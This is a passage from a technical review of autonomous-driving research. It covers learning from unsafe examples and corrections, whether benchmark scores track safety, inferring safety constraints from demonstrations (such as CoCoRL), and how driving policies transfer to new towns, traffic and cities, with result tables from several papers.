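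A camera-based version scored 73.3 and succeeded in 65% of scenarios. The best earlier camera-based method in the comparison succeeded in 33%, but Arasteh and colleagues had trained their model on short scenarios modelled on Bench2Drive. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning* makes a similar point about the benchmark as a whole.

Its routes are only about 150 metres long, and *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that they lie in towns where the models also train.

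The validity check doesn't model how other vehicles would react to the car, and it covers only the next three seconds. A path can pass every check and still leave the car stuck against a construction site. However, replaying recorded traffic is much easier than simulating drivers who react, and the improvement carried over to Bench2Drive's reactive traffic.

### Vision-language models that learn corrections

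Negative examples teach a policy what to avoid but not what to do instead. Two vision-language-action models (language models that take camera images and output a driving plan) learn from failures paired with corrections.

SafeAlign-VLA uses human drives as negatives. Tian and colleagues label a NAVSIM training sample as negative if the time to collision falls below two seconds at any point in the next four seconds. About 35,000 of the 103,000 samples meet this criterion. All of them had passed NAVSIM's own filter, so many probably show ordinary driving in dense traffic. For each negative, a program tries different speeds along the same lane and picks the path with the highest PDMS, the score from NAVSIM's first version, as the safe alternative.

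The model is first trained to turn the human's unsafe path into the safe one, with a written explanation of what was wrong. It then generates several paths per scene during reinforcement learning. Training moves the model towards the safe path for generated paths with above-average rewards, and away from the human's unsafe path for the rest.

In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) run the model on the training scenes and collect its failures, which are paths that collide or leave the drivable area. The simulator gives details of the failure, such as when the collision happens and with what. To find a correction, the program searches a bank of human paths for a nearby safe one, starting with those whose motion is most like the failed path. If a plan to turn left fails only because it cuts the corner, the correction will usually be a slightly wider left turn.

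Training on these corrections raised PDMS from 87.7 to 88.6. Using the human's actual path as the correction gave 88.2, although those paths scored slightly higher on average than the nearby ones. Leaving out the diagnosis gave 88.3. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that a correction is easier to learn if it changes only what was wrong.

### Whether a higher score means safer driving

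All four NAVSIM methods were tested with much the same scoring rules that supplied their labels or rewards. The two vision-language models show how the score can rise while safety falls:

| Model and training | Collisions (NC) | Time to collision (TTC) | Progress (EP) | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAlign-VLA: imitation | 98.2 | 95.2 | 81.1 | 87.8 |
| with negatives and corrections | 98.8 | 98.4 | 80.4 | 88.3 |
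| then standard reinforcement learning | 98.4 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 88.5 |
| or the full method | 98.6 | 98.1 | 81.7 | 89.1 |
| RefineDrive: corrections only | 98.7 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| then reinforcement learning on PDMS | 98.2 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| or reinforcement learning with safety first | 98.7 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

The SafeAlign-VLA version with the best collision and time-to-collision scores ranked only third among the versions on PDMS. In RefineDrive, using the PDMS as the reward raised the total by 2.5 points but lowered both of these safety scores. The extra progress alone added about 2.2 points, which more than offset the additional collisions.

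Sun and colleagues fixed this by changing the reward. A path that collides, leaves the road or comes too close to a collision gets at most 1, while any other path gets at least 2. Progress counts only for paths that avoid all three failures. This restored the collision score to 98.7, but the model had scored 98.6 before any training on failures. Almost none of RefineDrive's overall gain of four points came from avoiding collisions.

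A different simulator provides a more independent test. Zhang and colleagues ran their models in HUGSIM, which reconstructs real scenes and lets the policy drive through them, without any further training. Its HD-Score multiplies the share of the route completed by a score for safety and comfort:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveWAM | 64.0 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 27.2 |
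| NegWAM | 81.7 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 10.8 | 30.6 |

NegWAM's overall improvement came entirely from the easy scenarios. It did worse on the other three difficulty levels, where better recognition of danger should have helped most. HUGSIM also measures safety by collisions, road departures and time to collision, so it tests the policy in new scenes but with a similar definition of safety.

BeyondDrive completed 46.2% of its HUGSIM routes overall, compared with 41.4% for Latent TransFuser in Zhang and colleagues' results. It completed slightly less on the hard scenarios, 35.5% compared with 36.9%. The figures come from different teams, and route completion is only indirect evidence of safety.

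Tian and colleagues report a collision rate of 3.4% on DeepAccident, a set of accident scenarios from CARLA, compared with 5.1% for the next best model. But they used both its training and test portions, so the result doesn't show that safety learned on NAVSIM carries over to these scenarios.

A policy can also avoid collisions by braking all the time. To check for this, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, took reconstructed scenes, added a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and paired each scene with a pedestrian-free copy. They generated more training examples of the kinds the model failed most often, with a rule-based expert demonstrating the right response. When the pedestrian-free copies were left out of training, the model avoided collisions in 94% of test scenarios, but only by braking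 indiscriminately. When they were included, training raised ReCogDrive's collision-free rate from 39% to 77%, with almost no unnecessary braking.

Those percentages describe planned paths at fixed moments. In a test on a full-size car, ReCogDrive passed the pedestrian safely in four of five runs, compared with one of five before the training. With so few runs, luck could explain the difference. If the training had no effect and five of the ten runs were going to succeed anyway, at least four of those successes would fall to the trained version about 10% of the time.

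## Carrying learned constraints to new goals and more aggressive traffic

If every recorded driver turned left or right at a junction, the log contains no example of going straight across, and cleaning the log can't add one. But those drivers probably kept to much the same limits whichever way they turned, and those limits should also apply to a driver going straight.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), which infers such limits from safe drives and then plans for a new goal within them. Inferring the limits doesn't require knowing the demonstrators' goals, which may all differ, or having a model of how traffic moves.

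### Describing a driver by a few averages

A feature is a number measured at each step of a drive, such as 1 if the car is speeding and 0 if not. The feature expectations of a policy π are the totals that it accumulates on an average drive, with later steps discounted by a factor γ:

f(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Suppose there are two features, x for speeding and y for tailgating. Anna turns left in a hurry and has feature expectations of (0.6, 0.2). Ben turns right, slowly but close behind other cars, and has (0.1, 0.5). Carla does neither and has (0, 0). The convex hull of these points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Here it is a triangle, and its three sides are the inferred constraints:

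3x + 5y ≤ 2.8, y ≥ x/3, y ≤ 5x

A policy for going straight on qualifies if its feature expectations satisfy all three constraints. For example, (0.35, 0.35) qualifies because it lies halfway between Anna's and Ben's feature expectations. The policy doesn't have to imitate either of them, as long as its feature expectations fall inside the triangle.

The second constraint, y ≥ x/3, excludes a policy at (0.3, 0), even though that policy speeds half as much as Anna and never tailgates. The hull doesn't encode which direction is dangerous, so it excludes some policies that are obviously safer than a demonstrator. An engineer who knows that extra speeding and tailgating never make a drive safer could also accept any policy that does no more of either than some policy in the triangle.

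### Why a policy inside the hull is safe

Lindner and colleagues assume that every cost is linear in the features, meaning it is a weighted sum of them. If φ is the list of weights, a policy's expected total cost is φ · f(π), because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The proof then takes three steps.

1. Each demonstrator i is safe, so φ · f(πᵢ) ≤ κ, where κ is the cost threshold.
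2. The new policy is inside the hull, so f(π) = Σ wᵢ f(πᵢ), where the weights wᵢ are not negative and add up to 1.
3. Its cost is therefore φ · f(π) = Σ wᵢ (φ · f(πᵢ)) ≤ Σ wᵢ κ = κ.

An average of numbers that are all at most κ is also at most κ. This holds for any φ and κ, so the argument doesn't require knowing the weights, the thresholds or the number of limits. Suppose the hidden cost is x + 2y with a threshold of 1.2. Anna's cost is 1.0, Ben's is 1.1, and the policy's cost at (0.35, 0.35) is 1.05.

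This holds as long as the demonstrators are safe, even if they are not good drivers. But timid drivers produce a small hull, which leaves little room to plan for a new goal. Lindner and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators are close to optimal for a wide enough range of goals, the hull grows until planning inside it works as well as planning with the true limits.

The assumption of linear costs is easy to violate. Suppose one driver speeds for ten seconds on an empty road and another tailgates for ten seconds in a slow queue. A policy halfway between them has five seconds of each. But a policy that speeds and tailgates at the same time for five seconds has the same totals, and it is far more dangerous than either driver. A third feature that counts the seconds spent doing both at once would exclude this policy, since both drivers have a total of zero.

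The guarantee also covers only averages and assumes the demonstrators' averages are known exactly. A reckless driver who happened not to crash in the recorded drives would be included in the hull with a crash rate of zero.

### What must stay the same in a new environment

Nothing in the proof depends on how other vehicles move. The demonstrators' averages can come from one environment and the new policy's from another, provided that:

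- the features measure the same things over drives of the same length
- the costs depend on the features with the same weights and thresholds
- the planner measures the policy's feature expectations in the new environment
- at least one policy in the new environment falls inside the hull.

The second condition depends on the choice of features. Driving within ten metres of other cars for ten seconds may be harmless among patient drivers but risky among impatient ones. A policy could then match the demonstrators on this feature and still crash more often than they do. Using collisions as the feature avoids this problem, but collisions are rare, so estimating their frequency takes many more drives.

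The third condition requires candidate policies to drive in the new traffic, or in a simulator that reproduces it well, so CoCoRL is not a purely offline method. If the last condition fails, there is no policy to choose and the car needs a default, such as standing still.

### Left and right turns, then straight on

Lindner and colleagues tested the method at a simulated intersection, using five random seeds and demonstration sets of 30 different sizes. They compared it with idealised imitation, which reproduces the demonstrated driving exactly.

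| Test | Demonstrations | New situation | Idealised imitation | CoCoRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | same goals and traffic | – | best result | safe |
| New goal | left and right turns | going straight on | failed the task | safe |
| New traffic | among defensive drivers | among aggressive drivers | became unsafe | safe |

Imitation failed in the two transfer tests for different reasons. There were no demonstrations of the new goal to imitate. In the original traffic, the demonstrators' actions had been safe partly because other drivers gave way, so the same actions were dangerous in the more aggressive traffic, where drivers did not. CoCoRL could choose different actions because it carries over only the limits on unsafe events.

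Some of CoCoRL's safety came from standing still, its fallback when it found no policy within the inferred limits. Lindner and colleagues show how often this happened only in a bar chart, without giving the numerical rates. Standing still is also a safer default at the edge of a simulated intersection than it would be in the middle of a real one.

CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to reach a high return. The team inferred constraints on only four features, all of which measured unsafe events, so the method didn't have to learn that such events are bad. It learned how much of each the demonstrators tolerated, which is less than the phrase "learning constraints" might suggest but more than a hand-written rule provides.

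The comparison also included methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, which explains demonstrations with a reward function rather than with limits. These methods often performed poorly and produced unsafe policies. One weakness of representing a limit as a penalty in the reward is that the reward from a new goal can exceed the penalty. For example, a learned penalty of 5 for crossing a red light is enough to stop drivers who would gain 3 by crossing, but not a policy that would gain 10.

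Lindner and colleagues also tested transfer with 100 random seeds in gridworlds, simple environments in which an agent moves between squares. There they changed the rules of movement as well as the goals, and the learned constraints again carried over safely.

### What one unsafe demonstration does

The proof requires every demonstrator to be safe. Suppose two costs each have a limit of 0.7. One drive has costs of (0.6, 0.2), which are within both limits, and another has costs of (0.9, 0.9), which break both. An equal mixture of the two has costs of (0.75, 0.55), which break the first limit. A mixture stays within both limits only if the unsafe drive has a weight of at most one third. The hull therefore includes the whole line between the two drives, even though two thirds of that line is unsafe.

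In behaviour cloning, one unsafe drive among 200 safe ones of the same length makes up 0.5% of the loss. In a convex hull, that drive becomes a corner, and adding more safe drives doesn't reduce its influence. The planner maximises reward within the hull, so it also tends to move towards that corner whenever unsafe driving is faster.

One defence is to remove any corner of CoCoRL's safe set that depends on a single demonstration, but this would also remove the data from a skilled driver who is the only one to show that a fast turn can be safe. Mixed-quality data therefore needs to go through a reliable filter first, and a drive that was risky but ended well can still pass it.

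### Inferring limits from what drivers passed up

Most other methods for inferring constraints assume that if a driver could have gained by doing something and didn't, a constraint probably forbade it. For example, if a driver holds 50 km/h on an empty road when going faster would save time, that suggests a speed limit. The usual procedure, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, alternates between training a policy to maximize reward under the current estimate of the constraint and changing that estimate to forbid what the policy does but the demonstrators don't.

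Unlike CoCoRL, this normally requires a known reward, which is needed to work out what the driver gave up. It also requires letting policies drive, and some of them will break the limit before the procedure has found it.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested four versions on highway driving. They divided the recordings in HighD, a dataset of traffic on German highways, into 3,041 scenarios and put a simulated car among the recorded ones. The simulated car had to reach its destination while staying below 40 metres per second in one test and at least 20 metres from other cars in another. The demonstrations came from a policy trained with the true limit, because nobody knows the exact limits that human drivers follow.

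The violation rate below is the share of 100 test runs in which the learned policy broke the limit. The reward is what the policy earned before breaking it.

| Method | Speed: violations | Speed: reward | Distance: violations | Distance: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty added to the reward (GACL) | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Classifier (BC2L) | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Single most likely constraint (MECL) | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
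| Range of likely constraints (VICRL) | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

These results are poor for a limit as simple as a maximum speed. The method with the fewest violations drove so badly that its low violation rate is of little use. VICRL estimates how likely different constraints are and trains the policy to respect all those it samples. This makes the policy more careful, but it still broke the distance limit in nearly a third of runs. When Liu, Luo and colleagues imposed both limits at once, the violation rates stayed about the same and the rewards fell sharply.

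*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets the user choose how confident to be that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. With the confidence set to 70%, the method had fewer violations and higher rewards than the other methods in the same two highway tests. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) instead estimates the value of each action by combining expected reward with an assessment of whether the state is safe.

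Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, inferred a following distance from the human drivers in HighD. With every method they tried, the required distance between the centres of two cars grew with speed and corresponded to a time gap of roughly 3 to 4.5 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the distance was 60 to 80 metres.

That sounds sensible, but there is no true value to compare it with. It may well be too strict, since many of the drivers in Waymo's recordings kept a shorter gap. The other methods in the comparison also treated very large gaps as violations, presumably because the recorded drivers seldom left them. Gaurav and colleagues avoided this by adjusting the constraint so that the demonstrated drives always have a low cost. This adjustment would be harmful with unsafe demonstrations, because it would also lower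 the cost of tailgating.

### When the demonstrators break the limit themselves

Liu, Luo and colleagues also tested what happens when some demonstrators violate the constraint, but only on simulated robots. They added random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrated trajectories contained a violation. The learned policies violated the constraint more often as this share rose. The classifier and the penalty method degraded most. MECL was the most robust, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80%.

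Knowing roughly how bad each demonstration is should help a learner infer constraints. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) has a person sort demonstrations into groups and rank the groups by how badly they violate the constraints. A driving instructor could sort a log into clean drives, drives with mild speeding and drives with near misses, which takes far less work than comparing every pair. The method then looks for constraints that explain the ranking and doesn't have to train a new policy for each candidate. Papadimitriou and Brown report that it inferred constraints of varying severity more accurately than earlier methods.

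*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a method that generates bad examples instead of collecting them. The method fits a model of the system's motion to safe demonstrations, then uses it to find nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward. If a driver could have saved time by passing 30 centimetres closer to a kerb but didn't, the method treats the closer path as an example of forbidden behaviour. In simulated robot tests, the learned constraints led to safer behaviour than those of earlier offline methods, which also needed data from policies that might violate the constraints.

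This works only if the demonstrators drive nearly as well as their situation allows. If a hesitant driver let six usable gaps pass at a roundabout, the method would learn that those gaps are forbidden, and it would learn from a habitual tailgater that short following distances are allowed. Safe but poor driving, which CoCoRL can tolerate, therefore causes errors here. The motion model can also be wrong, and Zhang, Chou and Chiu analyse how its errors carry over into the constraint.

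### Limits that depend on the demonstrator's vehicle

Constraints are supposed to be easier to reuse than actions. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2020) learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot and applied it to two others, one with two of its legs disabled and one with a different body and goal. Both performed about as well as an expert. With constraints from two simpler methods, they performed worse than with no constraint. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) separates the part of the behaviour that serves the current task from the rest, and reuses only the rest for new tasks.

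Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning from safe demonstrations recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the smaller set in which the vehicle has already failed, such as by touching a tree. Safety engineers call the larger set the backward reachable tube. A safe driver never enters either set, so the two can't be told apart from the demonstrations alone. The difference matters because the backward reachable tube, like a safe stopping distance, depends on the vehicle, whereas a speed limit applies equally to every vehicle.

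Suppose the demonstrator is driving a van towards a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second. The van brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 40 metres to stop, so the learned constraint forbids being any closer at that speed. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs only 25 metres. If the car uses the van's constraint, it has to stay at least 40 metres away at that speed, even though it could still stop from anywhere between 25 and 40 metres.

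In the other direction, the result depends on how the van uses the car's constraint. Qadri and colleagues assume a planner that looks ahead using its own vehicle's dynamics, so the van would brake early enough never to enter the forbidden region. On that assumption, the risks are that the van is too cautious or that the planner finds no acceptable policy. A van that only checked its present state against the car's constraint would accept being 26 metres from the lorry at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and would then hit it at 43 km/h.

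To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated two versions of a simple car, one more agile than the other, steering around a circular obstacle. They collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. In both cases the learned constraint resembled the backward reachable tube they calculated separately, and it was larger for the less agile car. They did not train a policy for one car with the other's constraint, so their conclusions about transfer rest on the mathematics.

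They suggest learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that every vehicle avoids. With the van and the car, that would leave the car's 25 metres, which is closer to the true obstacle but still doesn't match it. They also suggest learning constraints on features that don't depend on the vehicle, which resembles what Lindner and colleagues did with unsafe events.

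### Planners in traffic they did not train with

CoCoRL was tested with aggressive drivers only once, at one intersection. More recent benchmarks test ordinary planners in varied traffic on a much larger scale. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 difficult situations from Waymo's recordings and had different kinds of drivers control the other vehicles. They created aggressive, normal and cautious drivers by training one policy with reinforcement learning, giving it the reward weights as an extra input, and then changing those weights.

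A planner scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise its score depends on comfort and lane keeping. SMART is a behaviour-cloned model of human driving. PDM-Closed is the rule-based planner that NAVSIM uses as a reference. PPO learned by driving among copies of itself. The hybrid uses PDM-Closed but switches to PPO when all of PDM-Closed's proposals score zero.

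| Planner | Recorded movements | Standard rule-based traffic | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious | All three styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 38.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 20.7 | 24.1 | 20.8 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 12.7 |
| PPO | 37.1 | 45.1 | 46.5 | 42.6 | 40.1 | 42.6 |
| Hybrid | 52.4 | 57.1 | 53.2 | 47.0 | 39.1 | 44.9 |

SMART, the cloned planner, did best among vehicles that repeated their recorded movements, the traffic most like its training data. Its score fell by nearly three quarters among cautious drivers. SMART was designed to predict traffic, so it may miss its goal for other reasons too, but those would not explain such a large difference between types of traffic. Reinforcement learning didn't solve the problem either, since PPO scored 59.5 among copies of itself, higher than in any of the traffic in the table.

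Surprisingly, cautious traffic was harder than aggressive traffic for all four planners. This may be because cautious drivers hold back and block the way, so the tested car never reaches its goal. The total score can't confirm this, because a car stuck behind a hesitant driver gets the same zero as one that causes a crash. CoCoRL's fallback of standing still would also score zero.

Simulated traffic can also make imitation look worse than it is. *CaRL* (2025) reports that imitation planners do reasonably well on nuPlan when other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, scoring 85 to 90, but have difficulty adapting to reactive traffic. The reactive vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model and stay in their lanes.

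*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces these vehicles with a learned model that behaves more like human drivers, for example by adjusting its path to let another car through. These are the scores on nuPlan's hard test set:

| Driver or planner | Intelligent Driver Model traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF, an imitation planner | 60.3 | 73.4 |

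PlanTF went from 15 points behind the rule-based planner to six points ahead, although neither planner changed. Two of the other three imitation planners also improved, and the third lost about one point. A low score in unfamiliar traffic can therefore mean either that the policy depended on the habits of the drivers in its training data, or that the simulated drivers behave unlike the drivers it will meet on the road.

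## Testing trained policies in towns and datasets they have not seen

Road layouts and traffic differ between towns, and sometimes so does the side people drive on. In *DiDrive*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how moving to another town affects policies in CARLA. They trained the policies offline on more than 7,000 drives in Town03, which has a multi-lane roundabout, tunnels and irregular junctions. They then tested the policies, without further training, in Town03 and in Town05, a grid of multi-lane roads with highway junctions.

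Expert programs produced 80% of the training data, and random exploration produced the other 20%. The data is therefore mixed in quality, but random driving is much easier to tell from good driving than habitual tailgating is.

### How DiDrive weighs risk

DiDrive generates its actions by diffusion, removing noise in steps. One network first decides how much attention each surrounding vehicle deserves:

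weight = σ((L − x) / k₁) × σ((W − |y|) / k₂)

Here x is the vehicle's distance ahead, y is its distance to the side, L and W set the range that matters, k₁ and k₂ control how gradually the weight fades, and σ is the sigmoid function. With L = 30 metres, W = 3 metres, k₁ = 5 and k₂ = 0.5, a car 10 metres ahead in the same lane gets a weight of 0.98, and one 4 metres to the side of that position gets 0.12. Vehicles behind get zero, even if they are about to overtake, but they may still appear in the lidar input. A second network uses the whole scene to reduce false alarms, such as a car in the opposite lane.

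DiDrive also weights the recorded actions. Like SafeDICE, it estimates a density ratio w, which says how much more common each action would be under a better policy. A guidance network g then learns by minimising the average of

w × exp(−g) + g

For a given noisy action, this is lowest when g is the logarithm of the average weight of the recorded actions that could have produced it. If half of them have a weight of 3 and half a weight of 1, g is log 2, or 0.69. Each denoising step shifts the action towards higher g. Finally, DiDrive generates 32 candidate actions, averages several networks' estimates of each one's value, and picks the action with the highest average.

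A collision or a road departure subtracts 100 from the reward, about what DiDrive earns in 20 steps of ordinary driving. It also ends the drive early, which loses more reward than the penalty does. There is no separate cost threshold.

### Success and reward in Town03 and Town05

Each policy drove 100 times in each setting. A drive counted as a success if the car neither crashed nor left the road within 1,000 steps. The three figures in each cell are for 20, 40 and 60 other vehicles.

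| Method | Success in Town03 (%) | Success in Town05 (%) | Reward in Town03 | Reward in Town05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiDrive | 92 / 88 / 85 | 89 / 86 / 81 | 4,903 / 4,714 / 4,296 | 4,398 / 4,258 / 4,085 |
| Diffusion-QL | 90 / 85 / 77 | 82 / 77 / 66 | 3,978 / 3,824 / 3,426 | 3,394 / 3,312 / 3,011 |
| CQL | 86 / 83 / 74 | 85 / 81 / 70 | 4,004 / 3,923 / 3,819 | 2,184 / 2,078 / 1,612 |
| TD3-BC | 87 / 83 / 72 | 81 / 65 / 35 | 956 / 788 / 540 | 3,971 / 3,570 / 2,715 |
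| Implicit Q-learning | 77 / 56 / 33 | 72 / 68 / 58 | 3,944 / 3,489 / 3,276 | 2,877 / 2,870 / 2,691 |
| OptiDICE | 21 / 20 / 17 | 8 / 7 / 7 | 1,175 / 1,064 / 1,017 | 1,116 / 882 / 502 |
| QGPO | 16 / 14 / 9 | 72 / 63 / 49 | 1,158 / 1,149 / 928 | −23 / 89 / 103 |

DiDrive had the highest success rate and reward in every setting, and its success rate fell by at most four percentage points in the new town. With 100 drives per setting, a drop that small could easily be due to chance.

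TD3-BC maximises estimated reward while a cloning term keeps it close to the recorded actions. In dense traffic, its success rate fell from 72% to 35% in the new town. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the cloning term, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Diffusion-QL also has a cloning term and its success rate fell by only 11 percentage points.

QGPO's success rate appears to have risen greatly in Town05, but the policy covered only 55 to 61 metres per drive there, so the car probably hardly moved in many of the drives counted as successes. DiDrive averaged 283 to 306 metres in Town05, slightly further than in Town03, so it didn't stay safe by standing still.

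Town05 may also be the easier town. Implicit Q-learning did better there than in Town03 with 40 or 60 other vehicles, and a grid may be easy for a policy that has learned to handle irregular junctions. Guo and colleagues did not train in Town05 and test in Town03, which would have been a useful check.

The only reported collision rates are for versions of DiDrive in dense traffic. The complete version crashed in 13% of drives, compared with 18% without the network that weights nearby vehicles. Even the complete version spent 30% of its time less than 2.5 seconds from a projected collision. Without collision rates for Town05, it is unclear whether the failures in that new town were mainly crashes or road departures.

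### Between Waymo's recordings and nuPlan

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested transfer in both directions between the Waymo Open Motion dataset and nuPlan's Boston recordings. They took 5,000 training scenarios from each and recreated them in the MetaDrive simulator with other vehicles that react. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, so they could crash in the simulator and learn from it. A policy that imitates only safe drives has no crashes in its training data, so these results are only indirect evidence about filtered imitation.

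The team trained five algorithms that maximise reward under a cost limit, each with and without an extra network that predicts how many steps remain before the next violation, up to 60. The agent receives this prediction as an additional input. If a training drive has a violation at step 100, the correct prediction is 30 at step 70 and, because of the cap, 60 at step 20.

The table shows Keswani and Bhattacharyya's results, averaged over all ten agents. Success means reaching the destination. Each collision or road departure adds 2 to the cost.

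| Tested on | Trained on | Success | Cost | Left the road | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Waymo | 85% | 1.69 | 18% | 73.1 |
| Waymo | nuPlan | 72% | 3.44 | 30% | 55.4 |
| nuPlan | nuPlan | 75% | 2.60 | 19% | 54.5 |
| nuPlan | Waymo | 68% | 3.25 | 12% | 49.2 |

Agents trained on nuPlan had twice the cost on Waymo's scenarios of agents trained on Waymo. On nuPlan's scenarios, agents trained on Waymo had a cost only a quarter higher than agents trained on nuPlan, and they left the road less often. Training on the other dataset raised the cost for nine of the ten algorithm versions on Waymo's scenarios, but for only five on nuPlan's.

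One exception was the algorithm OnCRPO, which reached its destination in 90% of Waymo's scenarios after training on nuPlan, compared with 82% after training on Waymo. But it drove far more dangerously after training on nuPlan, with a cost of 7.61 instead of 2.61. Predicting the next violation lowered the average cost after transfer in both directions, from 3.68 to 3.20 on Waymo and from 4.08 to 2.41 on nuPlan, although it made some agents worse.

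Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute the asymmetry to diversity. Waymo's scenarios averaged 85 vehicles, compared with 52 in nuPlan, and more of them included intersections. Both datasets supplied the same number of training scenarios, so quantity can't be the reason. But nuPlan's scenarios had almost twice as many pedestrians, and they all came from one city, while Waymo's recordings cover six. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

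*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about world models rather than driving policies.

### Cloned planners in Boston and Singapore

More direct evidence about imitation comes from planners that learned to copy human driving in one city. In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) used recordings from Boston, where people drive on the right, and Singapore, where they drive on the left. They tested the planners open-loop, meaning that they compared planned paths with the recordings and the planners never drove.

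With a standard image network, the planner trained on Boston data produced paths that collided in 0.32% of cases in Boston and 6.19% in Singapore. The collision rate of the planner trained on Singapore data hardly changed, from 0.58% in Singapore to 0.62% in Boston. The amount of training data is unlikely to explain the Boston planner's larger increase, since it had slightly more data.

However, the results depended on the image network. With a larger one, the collision rate rose from 0.37% to 3.49% even for a planner trained in Singapore and tested in Boston. With one network pretrained on unlabelled driving images, the planner trained in Boston had a collision rate of only 0.49% in Singapore, but the planner trained in Singapore did badly. Naeinian and colleagues trained each planner only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

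They also trained planners on single cities from NAVSIM. With the standard image network, the Boston planner had the highest average score in the three cities it had not seen, 56.8, although Las Vegas had six times as many hours of data. The Singapore planner had the lowest, 48.9, although training on Singapore had transferred well in the first test. Singapore had the least data here, and its traffic drives on the left, unlike in the other three cities.

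Two other studies report much lower collision rates for the same move. *RoCA* (2025) adds a probabilistic module to existing planners and reports that it lowers SparseDrive's rate in Singapore from 0.114% to 0.096%. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) finds that SparseDrive's rate rises from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in three Singapore districts. Letting the planner adapt during use lowered the rate from 0.45% to 0.25% in one district, but only from 0.51% to 0.47% in another.

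Training on several cities may reduce the problem. In *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026), a planner fine-tuned on three nuPlan cities achieved 80% to 99% of the performance in the fourth city of planners that had trained on that city. This test was also open-loop.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests cloned driving policies in nine-second simulated scenarios. A policy cloned from 3,200 Boston scenarios reached its goal in 42% of Singapore tests, compared with 55% for a policy cloned from the same number of Singapore scenarios. Training in a different city therefore lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points, but the Singapore policy still failed in 45% of tests, so much of the problem was cloning from so little data.

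In Singapore, the Boston clone left the road in 36% of tests, ran out of time without an accident in 20.5%, and collided in only 3.9%. The Singapore clone collided in 11% of its Boston tests. In one of them, it kept to the left, as it had learned to do, and hit an oncoming car head-on. Removing unsafe drives from the Singapore data would not have prevented this, because safe drivers in Singapore also keep left.

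Wang and colleagues then trained the Boston clone further in a simulator built from Singapore's map, among copies of itself. The reward covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, with a penalty for straying too far from the original clone. Success rose to between 87% and 94%. The same training on Boston's map improved success in Singapore much less, so the local map mattered as well as the extra training.

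### Clean demonstrations in a new town

At best, filtering produces a dataset in which every drive is safe. Codevilla and colleagues had such a dataset in 2019 because their expert program drove faultlessly, so their results roughly show what perfect filtering could achieve with the cloning methods of the time.

The clone learned from ten hours of driving in one CARLA town. These are its success rates, where success means reaching the goal in time without a collision:

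| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

In dense traffic, the share of drives that ended in a collision with another vehicle rose from 18% to 37%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 24% to 14%, perhaps because more drives ended before the car reached a pedestrian.

Training on more of the same clean data made the clones perform worse. In the new town and weather, a clone trained on 100 hours succeeded in only 13% of drives in dense traffic. Even on empty streets it succeeded in only 55%, and it failed mostly because it ran out of time. The extra data from the same streets had strengthened its habit of staying still once it had stopped.

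The loss of safe behaviour is clearest at red lights. In the training town, the 100-hour clone crossed 27% of traffic lights on red, compared with 47% for the ten-hour clone. In the new town and weather, it crossed 78% on red, compared with 64% for the ten-hour clone. None of the demonstrations contained this violation, but the 100-hour clone had learned to stop at specific lights in the training town better than it had learned to stop at red lights in general.

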